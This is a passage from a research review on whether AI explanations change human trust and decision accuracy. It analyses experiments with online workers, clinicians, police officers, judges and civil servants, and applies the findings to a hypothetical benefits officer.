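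### Text, bar charts and highlighting

Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, compared explanation formats on a task much like the officer's. Paid online participants looked at the records of 15 university students and predicted which would drop out, so that the university could offer them help. They gave a first answer, saw the AI's suggestion, and then gave a final answer. The AI was right about 11 of the 15 students. Of the 283 people analysed, 72 saw no explanation, 74 saw the important entries in the student's record highlighted in red or green, 63 saw a bar chart, and 74 read a written explanation.

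The researchers measured trust by how often people switched to the AI's answer after first disagreeing with it, which this report calls reliance. Highlighting made no significant difference to switching, but bar charts and text increased it substantially. Compared with no explanation, the odds ratio for switching was 6.5 with text and 4.9 with bar charts. Spillner and colleagues describe these figures as how many times as likely people were to switch, which exaggerates the change. If 36% of people would switch without an explanation, an odds ratio of 6.5 raises that to 79%, slightly more than double. The estimates are also very imprecise, and the true odds ratio for text could be anywhere from 2 to 22.

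The effect depended on whether participants said they had experience with AI. The table covers only cases where the person and the AI initially disagreed.

| Format (people in the group) | AI experience | Switched to right advice | Switched to wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text (74) | No | 76.7% | 73.3% |
| Text (74) | Yes | 51.1% | 36.9% |
| Bar chart (63) | No | 72.6% | shown only in a chart |
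| Bar chart (63) | Yes | 53.0% | 59.0% |
| All four conditions (283) | No | 51.0% | 40.2% |
| All four conditions (283) | Yes | 47.1% | 32.3% |

People without AI experience who read the text explanation followed the AI about three times in four, whether it was right or wrong, so the text persuaded them but barely helped them tell good advice from bad. People with experience were harder to persuade, but how well they told good advice from bad depended on the format. With text, they followed right advice more often than wrong advice by 14 percentage points. With bar charts, they followed wrong advice slightly more often.

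These percentages are uncertain because each person saw at most four wrong suggestions, and the last column includes only those where the person's first answer was right. Spillner and colleagues give the number of people per format but not how many of them had AI experience, so some rows may describe quite small groups.

The formats were also not all tested with the same AI. The no-explanation and highlighting groups took part in a first round, where the researchers decided the AI's suggestions in advance and made explanations to fit them. The text and bar-chart groups took part in a second round, which used a trained model. Part of the apparent advantage of text and charts over highlighting may therefore come from the change of AI. This problem does not affect the comparison between text and bar charts.

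But the texts and bar charts differed in content as well as format, although Spillner and colleagues describe the information in them as the same. ChatGPT wrote the texts from the attributions shown in the charts, but the example text also includes reasons that no attribution could supply, such as that low unemployment may have helped the student find part-time work. An officer who read a similar paragraph about a claimant might think the model had calculated such reasons.

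### Short and long explanations

The example text is also about 270 words long, and few people would read that much for each of 15 students. In the second round, the researchers hid an instruction inside one explanation that told participants to choose the wrong answer. Of those who had passed an ordinary attention check, 87% missed the instruction. They may have read other explanations more closely, because this one came with an easy case in which the AI agreed with them, and people spent only about half as long on their final answer when the AI agreed. They also took about four times as long with text as with no explanation. Even so, many people were probably persuaded by texts they had only skimmed.

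Among clinicians, shorter explanations seem to raise trust more. Rosenbacke concludes that explanations raised clinicians' trust particularly when they were clear, concise and relevant to practice. Physicians and pharmacists interviewed by Naiseh and colleagues skipped explanations that delayed their decision or seemed redundant or too complex. These results may be compatible with the earlier findings, because a detailed paragraph could impress someone who sees 15 of them on one occasion but irritate someone who has to read 40 a day.

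Spillner and colleagues' experiment can't isolate the effect of length, because the longest explanation was also the only one in prose and the only one with a story. To do that, an agency could give one group of officers the two-sentence paragraph about the score of 40 and another group a full page with the same facts and reasons. The test would need to run for several weeks, because officers may read the page carefully on the first day and not at all by the end of the month.

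### How large and how reliable is the effect?

Clinicians, like officials and unlike most online workers, know the subject they are deciding on. Of the ten studies of clinicians that Rosenbacke reviewed, five reported that explanations increased trust, three found no effect, and two found that trust could rise or fall depending on the explanation.

This count makes the evidence look better than it is. One of the five positive studies, a survey of 295 physicians in Taiwan, found that those who considered an AI's results more explainable were more inclined to trust it. This finding is open to the same objections as Rehman's correlation. In another study, researchers asked pathologists whether explanations had increased their trust. About 70% agreed and 10% disagreed, but people don't always know what has changed their minds, and the pathologists could easily guess which answer the researchers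 hoped for. A third study had ten participants. In contrast, when Gaube and colleagues showed 223 physicians X-rays with and without annotations, the annotations had little or no effect on trust. Rosenbacke rated the risk of bias in all ten studies as moderate or worse.

Other comparisons with an unexplained system also give small or inconsistent results. Jenytin's forecasting experiment had mixed results for trust measured by questionnaire, and explanations did not raise trust among Dutch police officers. Several of the better comparisons are consistent with no effect. An SMD of 0.40 is therefore better treated as an optimistic estimate of the average effect on stated trust than as a likely one.

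Explanations seem least likely to raise trust when people can judge the output for themselves. Participants in Hunsicker and colleagues' experiment could see the CVs, and physicians in Gaube's could see the X-rays. The explanation did not raise trust in either experiment. This is only a pattern across a few studies, but it fits Rehman's survey, in which perceived accuracy was more strongly related to trust than understanding was. An officer with the claimant's file open may likewise base her trust in the score mainly on whether it agrees with the file.

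Rosenbacke found that complex or contradictory explanations could also reduce trust. Atf and Lewis quote an argument by the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin and colleagues that readable models may create distrust as well as trust, because they let people decide which is deserved. If so, an average effect near zero could be good news, because explanations might be raising trust in good outputs and lowering it by a similar amount in bad ones.

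Hunsicker and colleagues' experiment can be used to check this because it included both accurate and inaccurate ratings. If the charts had helped people judge which ratings to trust, those who saw charts would have trusted accurate ratings more, and inaccurate ratings less, than those who didn't. Instead, trust was about the same with and without charts (the correlation between having a chart and trust was −0.05 for accurate ratings and −0.01 for inaccurate ones). This was true even though the charts for the inaccurate ratings contained errors that anyone could have found by looking at the CV.

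## Do explanations make judgements more accurate?

Adding an explanation to AI advice makes people's decisions slightly more accurate on average, but most of the benefit of explained advice comes from the advice itself. The main evidence is a meta-analysis by Haag, published this year, which pools 33 experiments from 27 articles. Participants sorted cases into categories, such as whether a borrower would repay a loan or whether a hotel review was fake. Haag compared the share of correct decisions between groups given different kinds of support.

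People given AI advice with an explanation did clearly better than people with no AI (standardised mean difference (SMD) 0.52, 95% confidence interval 0.28 to 0.76, about 4,600 people). People given an explanation did only slightly better than people given AI advice alone (SMD 0.09, interval 0.01 to 0.16, about 7,700 people).

### What the explanation adds to the advice

Only the second figure measures the explanation, because the better results in the first comparison could be due to the AI's advice alone.

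Comparing people who see explained AI predictions only with people who have no AI can make explanations seem more helpful than they are. *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (Alufaisan, Marusich and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment in which 300 online workers predicted either whether someone had a high income or whether a defendant would reoffend within two years. One group had no AI, one saw an AI's prediction, and one saw the prediction with a rule that explained it. In the income task, both AI groups were more accurate than the group without AI, and they did not differ significantly from each other (p = 0.28). The researchers point out that without the group that saw only predictions, they could reasonably, but wrongly, have concluded that explanations improve decisions.

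By subtraction, about 0.4 of the 0.52 in Haag's first comparison comes from the AI's output. This estimate is rough because the two figures used in the subtraction come from partly different experiments.

An SMD of 0.09 is about one percentage point of accuracy, so an officer who took an extra minute to read the explanation on each of 100 claims would spend an hour and forty minutes to get about one more decision right. That could be a good use of her time if a wrong decision would stop someone's rent money, but a poor one if a colleague would catch the mistake the next day.

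Results vary between experiments. In one by Buçinca and colleagues (2020), which Haag summarises, people judged the fat content of meals from photographs. Seeing similar examples helped them notice the AI's errors, and they did better than people who saw only its predictions. In an investment game run by Bauer and colleagues (2023), attributions changed how people weighed the information about borrowers, which sometimes led them to follow wrong predictions and do worse. Chance accounts for about half of the variation between results, and most of the rest comes from five of the 68 comparisons in the analysis. Without those five, the share not due to chance falls to 15%, though removing the most unusual results always makes the rest look more alike. The average did not depend on those five comparisons and is 0.10 without them.

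In some of these experiments, changes in accuracy also did not match changes in stated trust. With explanations, visitors to an art festival judged mushrooms more accurately and people in another study predicted product sales more accurately, but neither group trusted the AI more. Ma and colleagues (2024) tested two tasks closer to an official's work, predicting reoffending and rating people's credit. Explanations raised trust in both, but their effect on accuracy varied with the method used to generate them. An agency could not have predicted the change in accuracy from the change in trust in any of these three studies.

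### Weaker studies report larger gains

Haag also rated how likely each experiment was to give a biased result. Experiments lost marks if, for example, the researchers did not describe how they had assigned people to groups, or if they dropped participants after assigning them. Dropping participants can create a false effect. If an attention check removes more careless people from the group with explanations than from the other group, the people left in the first group will be more careful and will do better even if the explanations do not help them.

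| Experiments included | Effect of adding an explanation (SMD) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |
| Low risk of bias | 0.05 | −0.04 to 0.14 |
| Some concerns | 0.11 | −0.04 to 0.25 |
| High risk of bias | 0.28 | 0.11 to 0.45 |
| All except high risk | 0.07 | −0.01 to 0.15 |

The effect is 0.28 in the high-risk experiments, more than five times as large as in the low-risk ones, where it is not statistically significant. Only four of the 33 experiments were high-risk, so the 0.28 estimate is based on little evidence. But without those four, the overall average falls to 0.07 and is narrowly non-significant (p = 0.06).

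Effects of 0.09 and 0.07 are practically the same, so the loss of significance matters less than it may seem. Both intervals lie below 0.2, the conventional threshold for a small effect. The pattern across the groups is more informative, because it suggests that even 0.09 is probably too high. Haag draws the same conclusion.

Haag rated experiments as low-risk if their only fault was that the researchers had not published a plan in advance, because many fields do not expect one. This is understandable, but without a published plan, the researchers could have chosen the analysis that looked best. For the middle group, the article also reports a p-value of 0.02 and an interval that includes zero, which cannot both be right. Haag did not find signs that researchers had left disappointing results unpublished.

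In comparisons with no AI, by contrast, the low-risk experiments gave a larger effect (0.62) than those with some concerns (0.37), although the difference could be due to chance. Weak studies therefore do not seem to account for the benefit of having AI advice, but they may account for part of the benefit of explaining it.

Haag reports that an earlier meta-analysis of nine articles, by Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues (2022), also found a small positive effect of explanations over AI-only support, but the effect was not statistically significant. The two analyses share some articles, so neither independently confirms the other. Haag's estimate is more precise because it draws on three times as many articles, but the effect is still small.

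### Does one type of explanation work better?

Of the explanation types Haag compared, only feature attributions had a statistically significant effect on accuracy, with an SMD of 0.11 (0.02 to 0.19). The SMD was 0.07 (−0.14 to 0.27) for similar past cases and −0.02 (−0.26 to 0.21) for counterfactuals.

The data do not support the conclusion that attributions work and counterfactuals don't. The differences between the types of explanation are well within what chance could produce (p = 0.49). The estimate for attributions is significant mainly because it is more precise. The results are consistent with counterfactuals also having a true effect of 0.11, or nearly twice that.

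The counterfactual category also includes a different kind of explanation. Haag counted "anchors" in it, which are rules naming the features that fix the AI's answer, so that changing anything else would leave it the same. For the officer's claim, an anchor might be that undeclared income and repeated address changes are enough to put it above the threshold, whatever else is in the file. This is nearly the reverse of a counterfactual, which would list changes that would bring the score below the threshold. The rules in Alufaisan and colleagues' experiment were anchors, so its results count towards the estimate for counterfactuals even though no participant saw a counterfactual.

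Haag suggests that accuracy depends on how well an explanation suits the task. A hypothetical alternative could help someone learn how a system behaves, but may be of no use to someone who has to decide quickly whether a comment is abusive. This would explain why no type of explanation does best across all tasks, but Haag did not test this idea. Haag also could not examine whether factors such as users' knowledge of AI made a difference, because most of the articles did not report enough about them.

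The average of 0.09 may not apply to the paragraph written by a language model, because none of the categories covers it. Of the five explanations, this is now the easiest for an agency to produce.

### Lay people in the role of a court official

Some experiments give members of the public a task much closer to the officer's. In many American courts, a judge deciding whether to release a defendant before trial sees a risk score calculated from the defendant's record. Researchers have given the same kind of record and score to online workers. These workers are not judges, but experiments with them can test whether an explanation helps someone use such a score.

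In *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (2019), Green and Chen asked 1,156 people how likely defendants were to miss their trial or be arrested again before it, and another 732 how likely borrowers were to default. Each person judged 40 real cases and earned more for better predictions. The conditions included working without an algorithm, seeing its prediction, and seeing the prediction with a list of the features that had notably raised or lowered it.

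The participants gave percentages rather than yes-or-no answers, so the researchers scored each prediction like this:

score = 1 − (prediction − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Someone who predicts a 30% risk scores 0.91 if the defendant causes no trouble and 0.51 if he does.

The algorithm scored 0.803 in the pretrial task. People who saw its predictions averaged 0.774, and people who didn't averaged 0.750. Adding the explanation made no significant difference in either task. People who had to make their own prediction before seeing the algorithm's, and could then revise it, averaged 0.782, which was slightly but significantly better than people who saw the algorithm's prediction from the start.

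These scores leave little room for improvement, but they are less impressive than they look. Of the 300 defendants in the pool, 32.3% missed their trial or were arrested again. Someone who knew this and answered 30% for every defendant, without reading the files, would have scored about 0.781 (1 − 0.323 × 0.7² − 0.677 × 0.3²), more than the average participant who had the algorithm's help. Explanations may have failed partly because participants did not know how common the outcome was, which is a more basic problem than not understanding the algorithm.

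Green and Chen also asked people how confident they were in their decisions and how accurate they thought the algorithm was. More confident people did not make better predictions in any condition, and in two conditions of the loan task they made worse ones. People's ratings of the algorithm also did not correspond to its actual accuracy, with or without explanations.

The second of these was a hard test. Everyone used the same algorithm, so its accuracy differed between participants only because each saw a different 40 of the 300 cases. Most participants also never learned what had happened to the people they judged, just as the officer seldom finds out whether a claim she left alone contained an overpayment. But telling participants the outcome after each case did not help them rate the algorithm, and it made their predictions worse. Many began to answer 0% or 100%, apparently because every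 outcome they saw was one or the other.

Explanations had inconsistent effects on when people relied on the algorithm. In the loan task, people who saw explanations gave more weight to the algorithm's better predictions, which happened in no other condition. In the pretrial task, people who saw explanations gave the better predictions less weight.

Alufaisan and colleagues' results seem to contradict Green and Chen's finding about confidence, because their participants were right more often on the decisions they felt sure about (a correlation of 0.48). This may be because Alufaisan and colleagues asked about confidence after every decision and compared each person's decisions with one another, while Green and Chen asked once at the end and compared people. An officer could know which of her decisions are likely to be wrong without knowing whether she is more accurate than her colleagues.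 Alufaisan and colleagues give a single correlation for all their participants, so we can't tell whether explanations affected how well people knew which of their decisions were right.

### Counterfactuals and attributions in the pretrial task

Ibrahim, Ghassemi and Alhanai (2023), in *Do Explanations Improve the Quality of AI-assisted Human Decisions?*, repeated the pretrial task with explanation formats that agencies might use today. Their 559 online workers each gave 30 defendants a risk score from 0 to 10. One group saw only the defendant's record, another also saw the model's score, and four more saw the score with an explanation. Two of these four groups saw three counterfactuals, altered versions of the record that would have moved the defendant between high and low risk. Any feature could change in the "diverse" version, but only age, prior convictions and the seriousness of the charge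 could change in the "selective" version. Of the other two groups, one saw all the features that SHAP identified as raising or lowering the score, and the other saw only the strongest in each direction.

The researchers used Green and Chen's scoring rule to calculate how much of the gap between unaided people and the model each group closed. 0 means the group did no better than people without the model, and 1 means it did as well as the model.

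| What participants saw | Average prediction score | Share of the distance covered |
|---|---|---|
| Model's score only | 0.76 | 0.56 |
| All SHAP features | 0.76 | 0.54 |
| Strongest SHAP features | 0.75 | 0.47 |
| Diverse counterfactuals | 0.75 | 0.45 |
| Selective counterfactuals | 0.74 | 0.38 |

People did better with any of these than with the record alone, but none of the explanations improved on the score without one. Average performance was slightly lower with each of the four explanations, though the experiment does not establish that explanations did harm.

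In three of the four groups, participants rated the explanations between moderately and very useful. But participants who found them more useful did not predict more accurately.

When the model was wrong, people who saw diverse counterfactuals predicted more accurately than people who saw only the score. No other format had this effect. Agencies want this from human oversight, but the group's overall average did not rise, so its members probably became less accurate when the model was right. They may simply have given the model less weight in every case, which would explain both changes. Testing four formats also made it more likely that one would show a benefit by chance.

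In every condition, participants lowered the model's scores more for Black defendants than for white ones, and some explained that they expected algorithms to be biased against Black people. The difference was largest among participants who saw diverse counterfactuals, at 0.59, compared with 0.15 among those who saw the score without an explanation. Whether these adjustments make decisions fairer depends on whether the model was biased in the way people assumed, and participants who saw diverse counterfactuals could not reliably judge its fairness.

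### How the older studies compare with the pooled estimate

Haag's analysis, which required decisions that could be marked right or wrong, does not include the studies by Green and Chen or by Ibrahim and colleagues. These two studies are therefore additional evidence, and they suggest that the effect in tasks like an official's may be no larger than Haag's average and could be zero. Alufaisan and colleagues' study is already part of that average, so it should not be counted again.

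That study was also too small to settle the question alone. Each of its six groups had 50 people, enough to reliably detect an SMD of about 0.56 between two groups. Alufaisan and colleagues write that low statistical power does not explain their result. This is fair for a moderate effect, but they would almost certainly have missed an SMD of 0.09.

Their more detailed results support the same conclusion. People followed the AI's correct predictions more often than its wrong ones, and explanations did not significantly change this. Only 14 of the 200 people who had AI advice were more accurate than the AI, and 10 of those 14 had seen no explanation.

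The models in these experiments were ordinary for their purpose and not very accurate. Green and Chen's pretrial model had about a 66% chance of ranking a defendant who went on to violate the terms of release as riskier than one who did not, which is similar to tools that courts use. The studies' age therefore matters less for the scores than for the explanations, because no participant read an explanation written by a language model or could ask a follow-up question.

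### A positive result with radiology reports

*Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals' comprehension* (Genc, Ahsen and colleagues, 2025) provides the strongest evidence that explanations help. In this unusually large experiment, 4,302 online workers read an excerpt from a radiology report and decided whether it described something normal or abnormal. The researchers randomly gave them no AI, an AI's prediction, or a prediction with an explanation, and found that explanations improved their performance.

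This design includes a group that received AI advice without an explanation, so the effect of the explanation can be separated from that of the advice. Random assignment makes it unlikely that one group was better at reading medical text. If the three groups were about equal in size, about 2,870 people took part in the comparison between advice alone and advice with an explanation, more than a third of the number in all the experiments that Haag pooled for that comparison. An experiment that large can reliably detect an SMD of about 0.10, so its positive result is compatible with Haag's small average and does not by itself mean that the gain was large.

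The study's more valuable finding is that people whose first impression was wrong were more likely to correct it when the AI's recommendation came with an explanation, even if the recommendation was also wrong. Genc and colleagues had predicted this because a bad reason can damage a claim more than no reason. A reader who shares the AI's mistaken view may begin to doubt that view after seeing a poor argument for it. The usual measures of reliance would miss these corrections.

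Hunsicker and colleagues found nearly the opposite in an experiment with job applications, where charts with visible errors drew people towards the algorithm's wrong ratings. The difference may be due to the material. A radiology report already contains the radiologist's findings in words, so a reader who looks again at the right sentence can often see the answer. Alufaisan and colleagues noticed a similar divide in earlier research. Explanations helped in two of the experiments they cite, which used photographs of food and the text of hotel reviews. The experiments that found no benefit used lists of facts about defendants, borrowers, incomes or houses.

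Some explanations about a benefit claim point the officer to evidence she can check, and others don't. If an explanation refers her to a council letter about a rehousing, she can read it and see that the address changes were innocent. If the explanation is that undeclared income added 15 points, the file may contain nothing that shows whether this claimant was overpaid.

Genc and colleagues also found that explanations helped more when people had little confidence in themselves and when the AI's confidence in its prediction was high. Low confidence is reasonable in a layperson reading a medical report. An officer with fifteen years' experience of benefit claims will probably be more confident in her first impression, so she may gain less from an explanation than these readers did, while a recruit in her first month may gain more.

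## What happens when the decision-maker is a public official?

In the most direct experiment with serving officials, explanations made no detectable difference to trust. Trust depended on whether the advice agreed with what the official already thought. Other studies show how officials read explanations and how they treat algorithmic advice in general, but most lack either a comparison group or a correct answer to check judgements against, so they are weak evidence on accuracy.

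### Dutch police officers and two escape routes

*‘Just like I thought’* (Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen, 2023) reports a 2021 online survey that tested 124 Dutch street-level police officers. Each officer read up to three scenarios (a burglary, a cash-machine robbery and a stabbing), which gave 294 decisions. In each one, the officer had to help close off the area by going to one of two places marked on a map. A mock AI system, based on one the Dutch police were developing, recommended one of the two.

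The researchers had interviewed officers to find out which place most would choose. After a cash-machine robbery, for example, officers expect the suspects to leave in a fast car by the motorway, so the place near the motorway matched their professional judgement and the other contradicted it. The researchers randomly varied which place the AI recommended and whether it gave a one-sentence reason. The reason for the place near the motorway was that robbery suspects often flee that way, and the reason for the other was that the suspects could then not escape into the neighbouring town.

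Officers rated their trust in each recommendation on five items, from 1 (no trust at all) to 7 (complete trust). The table gives the averages.

| AI's recommendation | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Contradicted officers' usual judgement | 4.73 (72 decisions) | 4.98 (90 decisions) |
| Matched officers' usual judgement | 5.26 (56 decisions) | 5.25 (76 decisions) |

In the main analysis, which accounted for each officer judging several scenarios, the AI's agreement with officers' judgement raised their trust by 0.377 points (95% confidence interval 0.132 to 0.622, p = 0.003). Explanations raised it by 0.133 points, which was not statistically significant (95% confidence interval −0.134 to 0.400, p = 0.328). The article prints both coefficients with a minus sign, apparently because of how the researchers coded the groups, but average trust was higher with agreement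 and slightly higher with explanations.

The study provides good evidence against a moderate rise in trust, but it could not reliably detect a small one. Trust ratings had a standard deviation of about 1.18, so the estimated effect of explanations is a standardised mean difference (SMD) of 0.11, with an interval from −0.11 to 0.34. At the usual 80% power, the smallest SMD the study could detect was about 0.32, and it had roughly a 40% chance of detecting an SMD of 0.2. Selten and colleagues accept that a larger sample might reveal a small effect, but doubt that it would matter in practice.

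Explanations may raise trust more when the officer disagrees with the AI. Average trust rose by 0.25 points when the advice contradicted the officer's view and not at all when it matched, but this difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.42). A larger effect under disagreement would still make sense, because an officer who already expects robbers to take the motorway learns nothing from an explanation that gives this as the reason.

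Officers also rated explained advice as only moderately more detailed than unexplained advice (SMD 0.40). The researchers wrote the explanations themselves, with help from officers, so that both recommendations would sound plausible. The experiment therefore tested whether a plausible-sounding reason persuades police officers, not whether an explanation from a real model helps them see what the model has missed.

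Officers who trusted a recommendation more were also more likely to follow it. Each extra point of trust went with about 1.28 times the odds of following (coefficient 0.243, 0.006 to 0.480, p = 0.045). In a simpler version of the analysis, an officer whose trust was 4 would follow the advice about 52% of the time, and one whose trust was 6 about 63%. But the researchers did not assign trust at random, and an officer who favoured the motorway from the start would probably both trust a recommendation to go there and go there anyway. The article also does not compare how often officers followed explained and unexplained advice, so we cannot tell from it whether explanations changed what they did.

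Nor can the experiment show whether anyone decided well. The crimes were invented, and neither place was the correct answer.

### Is it a bias to trust advice that agrees with you?

Selten and colleagues interpret their result as confirmation bias, the tendency to accept information that supports what one already believes. Their claim that officers only trust recommendations that confirm their own view is too strong, because even contradicting advice scored between 4.7 and 5.0 on a scale whose midpoint is 4.

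It can also be reasonable for officers to trust advice more when it matches their own judgement. Suppose an officer picks the right place 70% of the time, the AI picks it 80% of the time, and their errors are unrelated. They agree in 62% of cases, and when they agree they are right 90% of the time. When they disagree, the AI is right only 63% of the time, so it would be a mistake for the officer to trust it equally in both situations.

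In the same example, the AI is still more likely than the officer to be right when they disagree, so she would lose accuracy if she always followed her own judgement. And if the AI had learned from the past decisions of officers like her, the two would tend to make the same errors, so their agreement would be much weaker evidence that they were right. Selten and colleagues similarly argue that officers may catch faulty advice that contradicts their experience but are unlikely to catch errors they share with the system, and that a system corrected for an old prejudice may fail to persuade people who hold that prejudice.

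This means the benefits officer's view of people who move often matters more than the format of the explanation. If she already thinks they are hiding something, she will see "+10 for address changes" as confirmation.

### Spotting wrong suggestions

In *Will algorithms blind people?*, Janssen, Hartog and colleagues (2020) ran an experiment on government decisions that had correct answers. Participants decided without support, with suggestions from business rules, or with suggestions from machine learning. Business rules are explicit instructions that people have written, such as "refer any claim with undeclared income above a set amount", so a user can trace a suggestion to the rule behind it. Both kinds of suggestion could be wrong.

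Janssen and colleagues found that participants made more correct decisions with algorithmic support than without it. Explainable AI combined with experience helped participants detect wrong suggestions, though even experienced people missed some. The researchers conclude that being able to understand and trace a decision is not enough to prevent mistakes.

The finding about experience complicates the idea that an experienced official gains less from explanations because she is more confident in her first impression. Experience may also help her see when a stated reason does not fit the case. Both could be true, since she might reconsider less often but notice more when she does.

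There are two reasons for caution. Janssen and colleagues' summary describes the participants as decision-makers, but they may not have been serving officials. Business rules also differ from machine learning both in how they produce advice and in how easily people can follow it, so comparing the two does not isolate the effect of the explanation.

### Judges who set counterfactuals aside

*If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?* (Yacoby, Green and colleagues, 2022) reports a study of eight sitting judges in two American states. The judges had spent an average of 16 years on the bench and already worked with the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a scoring tool used before trial. The PSA uses nine facts, including the defendant's age, the current charge and past convictions, to calculate two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of missing court and one for the risk of a new arrest.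 Each court system has a table that turns the scores into a recommendation, from simple release to detention.

The judges thought aloud while deciding cases about realistic but invented defendants. For each case, a judge read the record and the recommendation and made a decision. The judge then saw counterfactuals, each showing how changing a single fact in the record would have changed the recommendation. After seeing them, the judge could revise the decision. The judges completed an average of 4.4 cases in about an hour.

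At first the judges misread the counterfactuals. Despite a tutorial and a comprehension check, they took the altered facts as new information about the defendant. Once they understood that the changes were hypothetical, they ignored them, on the grounds that they had to judge the actual person before them. After seeing this in the first four judges, the researchers coached the other four on what the counterfactuals contained and how they might use them, but these judges reacted the same way.

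A counterfactual is evidence about the tool, although the judges were right that a hypothetical record is not evidence about the defendant. The benefits officer can use her counterfactual to see that the referral depends on the address changes, without imagining a different claimant.

Yacoby and colleagues suspect that legal training caused the difficulty. Judges often reason counterfactually about a defendant's conduct, for instance when they ask whether a victim would have been hurt if the defendant had acted differently. These explanations were about the tool's calculation instead. The suggestion is plausible, but the researchers did not test it by giving the same cases to people without legal training.

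The study was also small, and the researchers recruited the judges directly and through other participants. Every judge saw counterfactuals, and the study did not define a correct release decision, so the results cannot show how counterfactuals would affect average trust or accuracy. They do show that an explanation can fail in a way a questionnaire might miss, because a judge could understand the explanation, answer the comprehension questions correctly, and still consider the information improper to use.

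### Estonian employment staff who trusted a tool but rarely showed it to clients

Employment staff in Estonia had nearly the opposite problem. They wanted explanations, but the closest thing they had to one did not give them what they needed. *Explaining It Your Way* (Weitz, Schlagowski and colleagues, 2024) describes a one-day design workshop with five staff from one department of the national unemployment insurance fund. Since 2020 the fund has used a system called OTT, which predicts whether an unemployed person will find work within 180 days and lists the factors that influenced the prediction.

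The staff said they trusted OTT. Its predictions mostly matched their own, and they had confidence in the people who built it. Yet they rarely used its output when talking to clients, because they could not explain it and feared this would damage the relationship.

The list of factors did not solve the problem, because it left out why the top ten factors mattered and what a client could do to improve the prediction, both of which the staff asked about. When they designed their own explanations, both groups in the workshop chose text over charts, partly because they could paste text into a client's action plan. They also wanted the explanation to appear only when they opened it.

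One of their sample texts explains that a client without a driving licence in a rural area will find it harder to get a job because fewer workplaces are within reach. This explanation is clear, useful and probably true, but it adds a reason that the model did not calculate, as the ChatGPT texts did in Spillner and colleagues' experiment.

Two participants said afterwards that they understood OTT better, and one of them expected to use it more. They had just spent a day discussing the tool with researchers, so the training may have helped more than any explanation format. The workshop had five participants, no comparison group and no measure of accuracy, so it is best read as an account of what one team needed.

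### Do officials follow algorithms blindly?

An explanation's effect depends partly on how officials treat advice that comes without one. Researchers worry that officials may defer to a machine despite contrary evidence (automation bias), or follow advice that fits a stereotype about the person concerned and resist advice that doesn't (selective adherence).

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2022), in *Human-AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision-Making*, tested for both in the Netherlands with two samples of citizens and one of 1,345 civil servants. Participants acted as members of a school board and chose which of three teachers' contracts not to renew. For each teacher, they saw a personnel officer's short written evaluation and a score from 1 to 10 for her potential. The lowest score never went to the teacher with the worst written evaluation, so participants had to choose between the two sources.

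The researchers randomly assigned participants to be told that the score came from a machine-learning algorithm or from human consultants. In the second citizen study and the civil servant study, they also gave the lowest-scoring teacher either a typical Dutch surname or a Moroccan one. The table shows how many participants followed the score and dismissed her.

| Condition | Citizens | Civil servants |
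|---|---|---|
| Score from an algorithm | 11.1% | 4.8% |
| Score from human consultants | 10.5% | 8.6% |
| Teacher with a Dutch surname | 8.6% | 8.3% |
| Teacher with a Moroccan surname | 12.3% | 5.0% |

The first two rows pool both citizen studies (1,509 people). The last two include only participants of Dutch descent (792 citizens and 1,203 civil servants).

Neither group showed automation bias. Citizens treated the algorithm's score much like the consultants', and civil servants followed it less (odds ratio 0.54, 95% confidence interval 0.34 to 0.83). Most people in both groups dismissed the teacher with the worst written evaluation.

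They may not have used the score well. Participants had read that it predicted teachers' performance with 95% accuracy. If that was true, people who ignored it nine times out of ten were rejecting a lot of good advice. The scenario had no correct answer, so the experiment cannot show whether they were right to be sceptical or relied on the score too little.

Citizens were more likely to act on a low score when the teacher had a Moroccan surname, but the evidence for this selective adherence is weak (odds ratio 1.50, two-sided p = 0.083). Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call the result significant because they had predicted its direction and used a one-sided test. Civil servants, by contrast, were less likely to act on a low score when the teacher had a Moroccan surname (odds ratio 0.57, p = 0.020).

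The timing of the survey probably affected the civil servants' answers. They took it in February 2021, a few weeks after the Dutch government resigned over the childcare benefits scandal. The tax authorities had used an algorithm that treated nationality as a sign of risk, and had wrongly accused thousands of families of fraud. About a third of the civil servants mentioned the case when asked for an example of how public bodies use algorithms. Among those who had not known before the survey that public bodies used algorithms, the gap between the algorithm and the consultants was smaller and not statistically significant (6.9% against 8.8%).

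The scandal is a reason not to take the survey as proof that officials resist bad advice. Tax employees checked the flagged claims by hand, much as the benefits officer would, and the country's data protection authority found that their investigations were discriminatory too. Civil servants may choose differently in a survey about teachers, with the scandal in the news, than they would when working through a queue of claims.

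Alon-Barkat and Busuioc varied the source of the advice but never explained the score, so their results do not show how officials would respond to an explanation. The results do suggest that the main problem may be getting some officials to consider a score at all.

### Scores in real decisions

Three recent studies examine decisions with real consequences. None of them tested the effect of an explanation, but they show how much a score can influence decisions without one.

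In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2026) randomised access to a risk score for 4,681 children reported to child protection in a Colorado county between November 2020 and March 2022. Teams of about five social workers met each weekday to decide which families to investigate. For about half of the families, chosen at random, they could look up a score from 1 to 20 that predicted whether a child would enter foster care within two years. The workers knew what the score predicted and what kinds of information went into it, but received no explanation of why a particular child's score was high or low. The trial therefore compared what this report calls AI-only support with no AI.

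Children later had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries if the score was available when teams discussed their cases. A combined index of hospital visits associated with abuse and neglect fell by 0.05 standard deviations, which was only just statistically significant (p = 0.046). Hospital records are an imperfect check on the social workers' decisions, since much abuse never leads to a hospital visit, but they are independent of those decisions.

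The workers achieved this without investigating more families or more of the children with high scores. A study that measured only agreement with the algorithm could have missed the benefit. Grimon and Mills think that workers with the score spent less effort piecing together a family's history and had more time for the new allegation, which the algorithm did not use. In notes from the meetings, teams with the score seemed to pay more attention to recent changes in a family's circumstances, which fits this explanation. But this is an interpretation of the notes, and the trial did not vary what the teams discussed.

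When a benefits officer has a letter from the council that the model was not given, the model's score may help her most by summarising the records quickly, so that she can spend her time on the letter.

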